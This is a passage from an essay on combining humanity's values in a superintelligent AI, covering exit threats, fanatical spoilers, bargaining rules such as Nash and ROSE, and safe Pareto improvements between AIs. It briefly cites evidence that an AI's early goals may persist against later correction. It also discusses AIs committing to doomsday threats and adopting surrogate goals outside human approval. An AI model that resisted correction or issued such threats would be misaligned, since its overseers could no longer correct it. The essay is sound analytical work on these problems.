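### Would the hatred survive extrapolation?

One reply is that the spoilers may not exist, because many people who want heretics to burn hold factual beliefs about God and the afterlife that extrapolation might correct. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. Much of the world's hatred seems to depend on mistakes, fear or bad company.

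The doubt about extrapolation helps only if it applies to nearly every spoiler, though. In Yudkowsky's example, the spoilers take everything if they are 1% of the population and hell is at least 99 times as bad as heaven is good. If extrapolation cured nine out of ten of them, the remaining 0.1% could still take everything with a hell 999 times as bad. An AI with most of the resources in the reachable universe might be able to create one.

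Such wishes also may not all rest on mistakes. Someone may feel, without reasoning their way to it, that certain people deserve to suffer. More knowledge can correct a false belief about what those people did, but the person may not hold one. If extrapolation removed the feeling anyway, it may have replaced the person's values with nicer ones instead of working out what they were. A designer who wants to rely on this reply needs an account of extrapolation that changes hatred without deleting whatever the designer dislikes.

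The hundredfold figure is also open to doubt. Yudkowsky's argument requires most people's values to have what he calls negative skew, meaning they think the same resources can do far more harm than good. People without this skew would have little to fear from a 1% chance of a hostile dictator, but those with it would lose the most, including anyone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters more than creating happiness. A baseline that penalized them for their values would be hard to defend, even if they were a minority.

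Cederborg's reviewer also doubts that a real superintelligent AI would have goals nearly as clean and easy to analyze as those of parliamentary CEV. This is a fair point about what such an AI would be like, but it doesn't make parliamentary CEV a better procedure to aim for. The reviewer notes evidence, too, that an AI's early goals may persist when people later try to change them.

### A world without the AI

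A natural fix is to keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for changes that make nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. The fanatics could no longer vote for hell, because the heretics would be worse off there than without the AI.

Cederborg objects that in a population of billions no action would be permitted, because anything a powerful AI might do, including nothing, will be worse for someone. Two people are enough to block every option. One regards punishing heretics as a moral duty and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. The other is a heretic who objects to being punished. An AI must either punish the heretic or not, and either choice harms one of them.

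Hatred alone does not produce this deadlock. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic have a machine that can bake 20 cakes. Each person gains 1 from every cake they receive, and the fanatic loses 1 for every cake a heretic receives. If the fanatic gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, every heretic gains 1, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, and nobody is punished. The list is empty only if someone's objection is too strong for any compensation to outweigh.

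Real fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that most objections can be overcome by offering something in return. But trading with a heretic is a much smaller concession than accepting a permanent ruler that lets heretics go free, and the procedure needs the consent of everyone on Earth. Critics have suggested ways around a fanatic who refuses, such as having the parliament build an AI that cannot punish anyone and so has no duty to. A strict fanatic would probably consider building such an AI the same offense, though.

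When the repair works in the cake example, the fanatic gets 11 of the 20 cakes instead of the two that everyone would get from an equal division. The fanatic gains this without bluffing, because accepting fewer than nine while each heretic gets one would really leave the fanatic worse off. A rule that gives everyone a veto rewards people for being hard to please, especially those who can only just be satisfied.

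People who are comfortable without the AI gain in a less sinister way. Suppose a rich group would have 40 units in a world without the AI and a poor group would have 5, and that the AI could produce 100 for them to divide. The Nash solution gives the rich group 67.5 and the poor group 32.5. The people who most need the AI, such as those with fatal diseases it might cure, have the weakest bargaining position because they would be worst off without it.

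"The world without the AI" is also ambiguous. If one company abandoned its project, another might finish a similar one a year later, and the groups that expected to control the rival AI would gain from this baseline. The baseline could instead be human extinction, on the theory that almost everyone wants to avoid it. But this would give great bargaining power to anyone who thinks it would be best if no more people were born, since they would lose nothing if the talks failed.

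### Majority rule without the dissenters

Another fix is to remove the lottery. If the option with the most votes wins, and all the delegates know this, then 1% of the population can't win concessions from the other 99% by threatening not to cooperate, because it would lose the vote.

Cederborg's 2025 post describes a drawback of rules that select an option able to defeat every other one in a direct vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Their favorite plan beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so any such rule selects it, even if the majority doesn't care much about the persecution. The minority's strong feelings have no effect, because the majority has no reason to trade with it.

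In ordinary politics, such a slight preference would rarely lead to persecution. The minority could resist, strike, emigrate or start a civil war, and a majority that barely cared would not take the risk. An AI powerful enough to impose any outcome would remove that risk. Pérez-Lozano's worry about permanent minorities applies much more strongly here, because the minority could not leave even unlawfully.

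The lottery would solve this problem. Suppose each member of an indifferent 51% majority would gain 0.01 from the persecution, but lose 1 if the minority won and ignored the majority's interests. A 49% chance of that outcome is an expected loss of 0.49, so the majority would drop the idea. But the same lottery would also let a hateful 1% take over the future.

Majority rule could be dangerous even without a large majority that has identical values and a taste for cruelty, which is hard to imagine. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after full extrapolation, would happily live in a world where they had rights but could own and hurt artificial people. They would do this because they enjoyed being masters, not out of hatred, and the artificial people would have no delegates.

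Designers could also give up bargaining, and with it the disagreement point, and have the AI maximize everyone's total satisfaction. To stop people with strong feelings from dominating, they might rescale each person's satisfaction so that it has the same variance across the options. Cederborg shows that this gives control to anyone with sufficiently narrow wishes. If someone finds exactly one of *N* possible outcomes acceptable and considers the others equally bad, the rescaling puts that outcome about √*N* standard deviations above the rest.

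Most people have many nearly ideal and many nearly terrible outcomes, so the gap between their best and worst might be five standard deviations. Eight billion such people could lose at most 40 billion standard deviations in total. The person with one acceptable outcome would outweigh them all if *N*, the number of possible outcomes, were more than about 1.6 × 10²¹, and an AI could arrange the world in far more ways than that. This person gains influence because only one outcome satisfies them, even though they have no exit and make no threat.

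### Cederborg's own repair

Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause. Whatever the voting rule, an ordinary person has almost no say over what the AI wants to do to them, because billions of other people decide it. He proposes limiting which preferences count instead. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approves of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else.

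The fanatics could then still ask for churches, land or a share of the stars, but their wish to see Steve punished would have no weight. The lottery would no longer carry a risk of hell, at least for people with delegates, so the heretics would have no reason to vote for a lesser punishment. This resembles Sunstein's preference for an enforceable ban on discrimination over a right to secede, because it protects people directly without giving them anything extra to bargain with.

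It is hard to say which preferences are about Steve. A wish to flood the valley where he lives is nominally about water, but it would affect him. A wish to create new people and make them suffer isn't about anyone who has a delegate, yet Cederborg's thought experiment includes a punishment in which the AI creates vast numbers of minds that the heretic will care about and then torments them. A rule strict enough to exclude every such case could also exclude many ordinary disagreements about land or the treatment of animals. Cederborg considers influence over preferences about oneself necessary but not sufficient for an acceptable design.

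He also argues that such an AI would no longer do what a group wants, since it would ignore some wishes even if nearly everyone shared them. Whether this counts against the rule depends on why one wants to combine people's values. Someone who wants a fair way to settle disputes may not mind excluding a demand that another person suffer.

### Separate shares of resources

Perhaps a group that refuses to cooperate should get its own part of the universe. This is closest to ordinary secession. An advanced AI might have enough resources to give every group more than it could use. If each of 100 equal groups received 1% of the total, nobody would need to persuade or outvote anyone.

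Groups whose wishes concern only themselves gain the most. A religious community that wants to live by its own rules can do so on its own share, so it has little reason to accept a compromise that requires it to give something up. This can make agreements rare. If philanthropists with different worldviews start with equal slices of a budget, and each has a project that fits their worldview very well, all of them may prefer keeping their own slices to any joint plan. A group that cares about how people live everywhere gets much less from its share, because most of what it cares about happens on other people's shares.

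Giving each group a separate share of the resources also doesn't remove the spoilers' leverage. If they control 1% of the resources and can do 100 times as much harm with each unit as others can do good, the total for anyone who cares about all the victims is again 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. The spoilers could create new people on their own territory and torture them, without having to win a lottery first. Others would concede nearly anything to prevent this. The spoilers lose this leverage only if a common rule forbids such uses, and if the groups enforce such a rule, they have not completely separated.

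Even groups with good intentions may do badly on their own. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* concerns things that many people value wherever those things exist, and warns against giving individuals total control over their own resources. Suppose 100 groups have 1 unit of resources each. A group that spends its unit on itself gets a benefit of 1. If it spends the unit on something that everyone values, perhaps preserving ancient ecosystems, each of the 100 groups gets a benefit of 0.05, for a total of 5.

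If every group contributes, each gets 5. But a group that leaves and keeps its unit gets 99 × 0.05 + 1 = 5.95 if the others keep contributing. Each group has the same incentive, and if all of them leave, they get 1 each. The exit payoff could be 5.95 or 1, depending on what the designers assume about the groups that remain. At the higher figure, every group could demand more than an equal share of the benefits, and no agreement could satisfy them all. Forethought points out that governments have historically paid for public goods by forcing people to contribute, and recommends spreading power widely while keeping the ability to tax.

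### Withdrawing support before the launch

In the cases so far, the designers decide what a group receives if it refuses to cooperate. Before the AI runs, groups can also act in ways the designers don't control. Investors can withdraw their money, engineers can resign, and governments can ban the project or start their own. This form of exit is closest to what Sunstein had in mind, since real people would be making the threats.

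A baseline that reflected people's real alternatives would give most spoilers very little, because someone who would like to create hell for everyone else usually can't do so, and can't stop a large AI project either. The random-dictator baseline gives such a person a chance at powers that no exit in the real world would provide. However, a baseline of real alternatives would not stop a spoiler who ran a government with nuclear weapons.

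The unsigned comment under the Arbital article in effect adopts this baseline by proposing to give each person enough influence to leave no incentive to defect. The commenter denies that equal weight for every living person is an obvious point for rivals to agree on. Alice may favor it, but Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weights that reflect people's present influence. Dennis would include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would include future generations. All five can make a case, and if the purpose is to avoid a fight, Carol's proposal has the advantage of not provoking the people most able to start one.

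The commenter also imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to treat people decently. Dividing all property equally would outrage some people, and leaving everything as it is would outrage others. Both groups would have a point, so neither option is neutral.

Suppose the future is worth 100 units. A leading AI company could secure 30 by going its own way, a government could secure 20, and the rest of humanity could secure nothing. An agreement has to give the company at least 30 and the government at least 20, or they will leave. The commenter's principle does not determine who gets the other 50. If the three bargain as equals under the Nash solution, each gets a third of the 50, so the rest of humanity ends up with about 17. If the 50 is instead divided equally among people, the rest of humanity gets nearly all of it, which is almost half of the total, and the company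 and the government still get enough to stay.

But it may be impossible to offer them enough. If two companies each believe they have a 60% chance of winning a race for the whole 100 units, each will want 60 units to give up the race, or 120 in total. At least one must be too optimistic, but an agreement has to satisfy both companies as they are now, before any extrapolation has corrected their beliefs. Equal weights would avoid the haggling, if the companies could be persuaded to accept them.

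Arbital suggests a more limited role for the people whose support the project needs. In its example, Fred pays for the AI, Grace builds it, and Evelyn merely decides not to oppose it. They worry that everyone's combined values might turn out to be horrible, as in the case of the 90% who would enjoy owning artificial people. Arbital therefore proposes a check in several steps:

- The AI works out the combined idealized values of everyone on Earth, with equal weight for each person.
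- It then extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed, and they can only approve or reject the result.
- If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone, but leaves out the parts of people's values that would disregard others if they had unchecked power.
- The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people reconsider what to do.

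The contributors get a veto but no larger share of the outcome, and they can't amend it in their own favor. Under Arbital's proposal, the AI would also ignore any strategic reason for voting no, such as hoping for a better result in the next round. The contributors should judge only whether the outcome is too terrible to allow. Such a veto would also protect other people from spoilers, as long as the contributors objected to what the spoilers had won.

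Someone replied to the comment by pointing to this proposal and to Arbital's reasons for including everyone, and admitted that they probably wouldn't be satisfying. Neither solves the commenter's main problem, because a company that could secure 30 units alone, and would get almost nothing under equal weights, may not be content with a right to reject horrible outcomes. Arbital is relying on contributors to care about more than their own share.

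### People with no power to leave

If influence depended entirely on the power to defect, billions of people would be guaranteed little or nothing, whatever their idealized values were. Small children can't withdraw support from an AI project, and neither can people in prisons or refugee camps. Most workers and voters have some leverage together but almost none alone.

They might still do well if more powerful people cared about them. Relatives might object to a child's exclusion, as Arbital notes, and the child then benefits, in effect, from the relatives' exit threat. An uncontacted tribe has no relatives in positions of influence, so it would have to depend on the goodwill of strangers. A share that comes from someone else's concern also lasts only as long as that person is willing to use their influence to protect it.

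Animals are in a similar position in the version of CEV that Arbital defends. They have no vote and depend on people who are willing to use some of their influence on animals' behalf. Arbital considers this a reasonable way to avoid conflict among people who disagree about animals, and notes that animals can't become angry about being excluded. But powerless humans get a vote partly because ignoring them would be unkind. Someone who accepts that reason has given up the idea that influence should depend on the power to defect, and needs another principle to decide who else should get a vote out of kindness.

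Bargaining power also depends on timing. Before the launch, a government or a union of engineers may be able to stop the project. Once the AI is in charge, leaving may be impossible for any group, so a promise to reconsider their shares later would be worth little unless the AI had to keep it. Quebec nationalists learned a similar lesson after the province voted to stay in Canada in 1980. Groups with power would therefore have reason to demand that their shares be fixed in advance, when people without power are least able to object.

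## Would idealized negotiators threaten to leave, and which rules would stop it paying?

When a group demands a fixed share before the launch, its present fears and mistakes shape the demand. Idealized delegates would recognize one another's bluffs, and some might decide that extortion is wrong. But extrapolation can't change what people did before it, and knowing more may make some threats easier to carry out.

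### Real groups, before extrapolation

Idealizing the negotiators does not stop governments and companies from making threats before the launch, some of them bluffs. Arbital suggests setting up commitments and checks early, so that whoever later builds the AI has to follow the agreed plan. That could bind a later project, but someone must first persuade the groups with the best alternatives to an agreement to sign.

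People might also object to extrapolation itself. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suspect that most people would see no sense in such moral reflection, expect it to change little, or find their idealized selves undesirably alien. Some might accept only a limited kind of reflection, one that can't depart from a religious doctrine or another chosen starting point. A powerful group could make this limit a condition of its support. Its delegates would then enter the negotiation with one position that no argument could change, while everyone else's delegates would have reconsidered theirs.

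A group could also harden its values in advance. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* points out that some bargaining rules give people an incentive to change their preferences before they negotiate. Suppose a community raises its children to regard any compromise over a holy city as worse than no agreement. Extrapolation would undo this preference if it depended on false beliefs about the city's history, but perhaps not if the children simply came to love the city that way. Their delegates would then sincerely hold a position that their grandparents adopted as a tactic, so a threat to leave wouldn't be a bluff.

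The outcome also depends on how groups are defined. Suppose two equally large groups would each get nothing without an agreement worth 100, and every group has to consent. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. If one group splits in half, there are three parties with about 33 each, so the two halves together get 67. Designers can prevent this by raising each group's gain to a power proportional to its population in the product that the Nash solution maximizes. The two halves then get 25 each. But a district with an unusually good exit payoff might still do better by bargaining alone than by sharing that advantage with its neighbors.

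### Delegates during the bargaining

Better knowledge should remove most bluffs at this stage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, AIs bargain by credibly reporting what they demand and what they would do if the talks failed. If North would get 40 outside the union, its delegate can't pretend it would get 55. Under the outside option principle, South can then ignore a threat to leave for 40 as long as North already gets more than that in the union.

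However, the ability to prove what one will do also makes it easier to commit to something damaging. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in its 2026 agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before discovering that their demands are incompatible. This can happen even if neither is bluffing and both are extremely intelligent. Each could promise to back down if the other had already committed, but might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

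Designers can decide whether idealized delegates are able to commit to a threat to leave. Nobody gets the chance to commit if the AI calculates a bargain directly from people's values. But if it simulates a long negotiation between delegates who can bind themselves, a threat to leave could be more believable than any politician's.

Reflection might still persuade people not to make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others, but warn that this could put them at a disadvantage. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat a great many of them. If reflection makes Bob too scrupulous to threaten her back but doesn't change Alice, he could lose most of what he has, even if she never carries out her threat.

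### Members who can renegotiate

Yudkowsky's original design lets the first arrangement replace itself, so members might renegotiate their shares later. A threat to leave would then have only as much force as the AI's rules gave it, but the groups would know who had done well under the first agreement.

Their wants may also have changed. Forethought observes that if a Nash bargain happened now, people whose wants are quickly satisfied might get most of what they want with few resources. Once they were very rich, they might value each further unit of resources as much as the last, and would be much harder to satisfy. A group that was content with a small share could therefore return and sincerely ask for a large one.

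A rule that keeps the existing agreement in force until members agree to change it would remove most of the leverage from threatening to leave, as a stalemate does in an existing federation. But groups that accepted bad terms when they were weak would have no way to make the others improve them. The rule also wouldn't remove a spoiler's demands if the first agreement had already granted them.

### Does the prospect of exit spoil the reasoning?

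Sunstein's claim about deliberation was that people who can leave have less reason to persuade one another. Extrapolation weakens part of this claim, because the AI would supply arguments whether or not anyone made them. A minority that had given up talking to the majority would still have its best case heard.

Where people's views converge through reasoning, a hold-out gains little. For example, a group can't win land by refusing to look at the evidence on vaccines, because the AI would work out what the group's members would think after looking. A group that liked things as they were could still gain by blocking an agreement, because Arbital's AI does nothing where idealized values diverge.

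Bargaining can penalize delegates for being open to persuasion. In the earlier example, A and B have disagreement payoffs of 40 and 10, and A's Nash share is 65. If someone convinces A during the discussions that independence matters less to it than it had thought, and that separation would be worth only 20, A's share falls to 55. If A had foreseen the bargain, it would have had good reason to avoid that conversation. Greater intelligence doesn't help, since a cleverer delegate would be better at spotting which arguments were likely to reduce its share. The deliberation claim is therefore most plausible for an aggregate if delegates reason together while knowing that a bargain will follow.

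Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to expect a lot of bargaining. If there are no objective moral facts, people have to choose how to reflect as well as what to value, and nothing ensures that they will reach the same values. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences contain the most well-being, and so about what to do with a galaxy. If there are moral facts, people may learn them without caring about them, or prefer not to learn them.

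Groups with similar values may also have little to offer each other. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by bargaining with Claudia than with Bob, because no single activity serves both gods. Groups that gain little from an agreement lose little by leaving it, so the most believable threats might come from groups whose values look much alike.

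### Deleting strategic concerns

Hiding the bargain from the people being extrapolated could protect their reasoning. Arbital proposes something like this for the contributors' check on everyone's combined values. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI would extrapolate them without that worry. Otherwise, people might scale back their wishes to win the contributors' approval, and the check would shape the future even if nobody voted no.

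Arbital applies the device only to this check and the one on the fallback plan. Designers could extend it to delete any thought about what a group might gain by holding out. In the example above, A would then hear the argument about independence and judge it on its merits.

It's less clear that what remains after deleting A's strategy is still A's volition. An argument for deleting it is that strategy mostly concerns means rather than ends. If your friend asks for orange juice, you want to know what they would like to drink, not what they would demand if they knew you always gave in. Someone who asks for 60 only because they expect to settle for 50 hasn't expressed a deep desire for 60.

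But extrapolation is supposed to add knowledge, and here the person whose wishes the AI follows would no longer know a true and important fact about their situation. Some values are also partly strategic. A small nation that has survived several empires may prize never yielding to pressure, and its people may regard this as part of who they are. Deleting this trait would change them, but keeping it would make them bargain harder than their neighbors. Similarly, in the community that hardened its children's values, the AI could trace the love of the holy city back to a tactic and delete it, but many ordinary values, including honor and loyalty, may also have started because they were useful in conflicts.

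Arbital also removes strategy from the contributors' own vote, which raises a similar doubt. Judging a result without comparing it to alternatives is strange, though people do something like it when they say they would never agree to slavery, whatever the offer.

A weak group with a just grievance does fairly well under deletion. It loses its ability to hold out but keeps its sense of having been wronged, which may matter under other people's idealized values. Deletion does nothing about sincere spoilers, because their wish to hurt others isn't a tactic.

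### A waiver of exit, or a fixed disagreement point

If deletion seems too intrusive, the rules can instead keep threats from benefiting whoever makes them. The simplest such rule is Sunstein's waiver, which designers can impose on imagined delegates by not giving them the option to leave. Real groups would need a contract they couldn't break. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, but they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. People who expect to gain from threats would have to give them up.

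A waiver takes nothing from a group that would be helpless alone, since its threats had no force. The main loser is a group that is treated badly and could manage outside. It gives up its only remedy, so the waiver needs to include a replacement for that remedy, such as a guaranteed minimum share. Spoilers lose nothing, because they want to stay and decide what happens to everyone else.

Designers could also fix the disagreement point so that nobody's conduct can move it, for example by using what each region would have had on a date before anyone proposed the scheme. If that date came before the trade treaty, North would get 55 of the 100 units, whatever it signed afterward. North would also gain no leverage by inventing new ways to hurt South.

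The weakness is that the real value of leaving keeps changing. If a neighbor later offers North terms worth 60 outside the union, North will leave rather than accept 55, unless a waiver prevents it. The same commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* suggests that the disagreement point should reflect what would really happen, so that both sides prefer the bargain to walking out. The commenter admits, however, that nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoided.

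A fixed date also preserves the injustices of that date. A people who lost their land the year before would always bargain as a landless people. Equal shares for everyone would treat them better, but would give powerful groups more reason to stay out. Against spoilers, a fixed point that is decent for everyone removes the risk of hell if talks fail, but fanatics who are hard to please could still hold out for a large share.

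### Counting only what each side would do anyway

A more selective rule ignores harm that a party would inflict only to win concessions. Diffractor notes in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that under the CoCo value, a party chooses a hurtful fallback only because it knows the other will make concessions to avoid it. If talks sometimes really failed, that party would regret its choice. Diffractor therefore suggests a disagreement point where each side does what is best for itself given what the other does, with the surplus over that point split equally.

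A wouldn't close B's railway for its own sake, so the disagreement point in that example stays at (40, 10) and A gets 65 instead of 67.5. In Treutlein's example of a player who can hurt another while slightly lowering its own payoff, the disagreement point moves from (−3, 2) to (3, 3), so the victim gets at least 3 instead of 2.5.

North's trade treaty would still count in full, because North really would be better off leaving to take it up. Under this rule, a party can't gain by threatening to leave out of spite, but it can still gain from having a good alternative.

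Diffractor acknowledges two large problems. The first is that there may be several such disagreement points and no basis for choosing between them. In one version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if they crash, they lose 9 each. Each driver would prefer to go straight if sure that the other would swerve, so (5, 1) and (1, 5) both qualify. Letting a trusted coin decide who swerves also qualifies, and gives each driver an average of 3. All three give the highest possible total, 6, so there is no surplus to divide and the choice of disagreement point determines what each driver gets. The second problem arises with more than two groups. A coalition's payoff depends on whether everyone outside it cooperates, and the rule leaves open whether they would.

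This approach can also deprive a mistreated group of leverage. Suppose a region gets 45 inside a union, could get 40 outside, and deserves 55. Under the rule, its threat to leave counts as mere pressure, so the region can only appeal to fairness.

Sincere spoilers pass straight through this filter. It asks whether someone would do the harm for its own sake, and they would.

Dealing with spoilers therefore seems to require a rule about whose wishes count, like the one Cederborg proposed. Another such rule is Arbital's fallback plan, which leaves out the parts of people's values that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. Arbital defends this as poetic justice, arguing that if it is acceptable to act unilaterally, the AI's builders may unilaterally exclude the people who would. But the rule could also apply to victims. Someone whose village was burned might, with unchecked power,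 show no concern for the people who burned it. Extrapolation might soften that attitude, but the fallback would still depend on what such people would do with power they have never had.

### The ROSE value

The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, is a more precise attempt to make threats unprofitable. It is easiest to understand when Bob can choose between several actions and Alice can only pay him. Alice pays Bob to choose the action that is best for the two of them together. She pays just enough to leave him as well off as his own favorite action would, and she keeps the rest.

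Suppose Bob has a button that would cost Alice $1,000, and he doesn't care whether he presses it. He gets nothing for leaving it alone. If he would instead enjoy pressing it as much as receiving $10, he gets $10 for not pressing it, whereas the CoCo value would give him $505.

When both can act, the rule considers each order of moves:

1. The player who goes first picks an action, expecting the other to respond selfishly. The first player then pays the other just enough to respond in the way that is best for both.
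2. What the first player has left after this payment is that player's claim.
3. The second player proposes the best joint plan, guarantees the first player's claim, and keeps the remainder.

Each player's ROSE value is the average of what they get from going first and going second.

This resists threats. A theorem shows that if every player has buttons that destroy other players' payoffs without affecting the payoff of whoever presses them, everyone's ROSE value stays the same, however strong the buttons are. With two players, the first player's claim is the best total minus what the other could get by responding selfishly. A button that destroys 1,000 units lowers both amounts by 1,000, so the claim doesn't change.

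The theorem covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the victim does. Suppose South owns a port that earns it 10 units a year, and North could earn 8 from the port if South handed it over. The ROSE value gives South 10 and North nothing. These values stay the same if North acquires a weapon that would destroy 1,000 units of South's property whether or not South keeps the port. But suppose the weapon goes off only if South keeps the port. If North goes first, South would rather hand over the port, so North can claim 8. If South goes first, North gets nothing. On average, North gets 4 and South's value falls to 6, even though South keeps the port in the best joint plan.

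An exit threat is conditional in this way, because the group will stay if the others concede. The ROSE value limits what such a threat can win but doesn't reduce it to zero. In the port example, North would also gain 4 with a weapon that destroyed only 20 units, because its gain depends on what it would get if South surrendered. Groups therefore have little reason to invent worse harms, but they still have a reason to make demands.

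Another objection to the ROSE value concerns a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away. The rule gives him one cent, however much she wants bread, because it ignores his refusal to sell, which looks like a threat to waste the loaf for no benefit. He could protect himself by phoning her before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she would then have to promise him slightly more than $1. If there were only a 50% chance that she would want the loaf, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she bought it.

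This reply works for bakers who can agree on a price before they bake. But a small people who have preserved knowledge of a medicinal plant for centuries can't go back and negotiate a price for preserving it. If they would gain nothing by keeping the knowledge secret, the rule gives them almost nothing, though they might reasonably feel that the rest of the world owes them more.

The outcome with spoilers depends on the disagreement point. When players can't pay each other, every ROSE outcome is at least as good for both as a coin toss whose winner gets their way but can't leave the loser worse off than walking away would. This limit stops a spoiler from using the prospect of hell if walking away is safe, but it gives no protection if walking away leads to hell. A protected right to refuse would therefore be useful here, even though the aim was to reduce the power of exit. There can also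 be several ROSE outcomes, so the parties may still have to bargain over which one to choose.

### Refusing to concede

Instead of changing the rules, the targets of threats could adopt a policy that makes threats unprofitable. Refusing every unfair demand would do this, but it would often destroy agreements between people who honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky instead proposes sometimes accepting unfair demands.

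Suppose someone proposes how to divide $10, and if you reject the proposal, neither of you gets anything. You think $5 each is fair, but the proposer offers you $4. You accept with a probability slightly below five sixths, so you still get $4 most of the time. The proposer gets $6 if you accept, which makes their expected payoff slightly less than $5, so they would have done better to make a fair offer.

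The same policy can answer an exit threat. Suppose South thinks that North's fair share of the union's 100 units is 55, but North demands 65 and says it will otherwise leave for 40. If South agrees with a probability just under 60%, North can expect just under 55, so it gains nothing by making the demand. But if North makes the demand anyway, perhaps because it sincerely thinks that 65 is fair, the union breaks up more than 40% of the time. South has to refuse more often when North's exit payoff is higher. If that payoff were zero, South could agree almost 85% of the time. If it were 60, no probability of agreement would keep North's expected payoff below 55, and South would have to accept that North was giving a warning rather than a threat.

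Unlike most of the other remedies, this one can help a weak group with a just grievance. A poor region that gets an unfair offer can refuse it often enough that the majority gains nothing by making it, as long as the majority loses something when the region refuses. But a majority with a self-serving idea of fairness can use the same policy to reject a just demand.

A threatener can also adopt a policy of carrying out its threats whether or not the target has resolved to refuse. Each side would then like to ignore the other's policy and have the other respond to its own, and intelligence alone doesn't determine who should give way. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds several common arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident.

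The policy fails against a sincere spoiler, which prefers to carry out its threat and can do so if the target refuses. The policy only ensures that a threatener gains nothing from a threat it would rather not carry out.

### Safe Pareto improvements

If threats can't be prevented, one can still try to reduce the harm done when someone carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this matters a great deal because, if bad things count for much more than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

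A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The parties can adopt one without agreeing on what is fair or predicting who would have won. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives the example of two AIs that make the same demands they would have made anyway, but accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if the talks fail.

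Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this could work in the game of Chicken above. They add an action that gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose it alone, but its total of 8 is more than the 6 available otherwise. The drivers first play a harmless copy of the game, perhaps by writing their choices on paper. They have already promised to take actions and make payments that turn each result into the payoffs in the right-hand column.

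| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the drivers' incentives are unchanged, and whoever would have swerved should still swerve. Neither driver is worse off in any row.

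This also limits how well the method answers Sunstein. The driver who would have won still wins, because the agreement preserves bargaining power. If North could extort 60 units by threatening a ruinous secession, it could extort the same 60 after both regions had agreed to make any secession peaceful. A weak group with little or no leverage gains none from the agreement.

The agreement might encourage larger demands, since failure would do less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that others will join only if the agreement doesn't lead any party to demand more, but it hasn't settled how to state this condition. An AI might appear to meet it by demanding 60% whether or not its counterpart joins. Yet the AI might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart would refuse to join.

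*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that keep their original demands but renegotiate after a clash if both sides propose the same improvement. In the agenda's example, one AI demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values. The other demands 80% and would trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both still try to take over, but the second AI doesn't trigger the device. Under certain assumptions about what the AIs believe, each would choose to join a scheme that leaves it no worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. That minimum is much better than doomsday, but complete concession could still be terrible for some groups.

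The parties also have to choose among possible improvements, which can restart the bargaining. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random two-player games at each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made improvements much more common but tended to make choosing among them harder, since payments can shift gains from one player to the other. In another of their schemes, the players sell an outsider a security that pays out when their choices would have led to a bad result, then share the sale price. A bargain that included all of humanity would have no outsiders to buy the security, though separate groups of bargainers could swap securities.

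Another kind of safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, which gives an AI something harmless to care about so that threateners target that instead. For example, an AI might acquire a strong dislike of blue spheres and concede as much to someone who threatened to make them as to someone who threatened its users. If the threatener carried out the threat, the result would be blue spheres rather than harm to users. An aggregate with such a goal would differ slightly from anything people wanted, and a well-meant rule against changing an AI's values without human approval could prevent it from adopting one when no human was left to ask. The substitution also works only on threateners who don't care which harm they do, so it wouldn't deter a fanatic who wants heretics to suffer.
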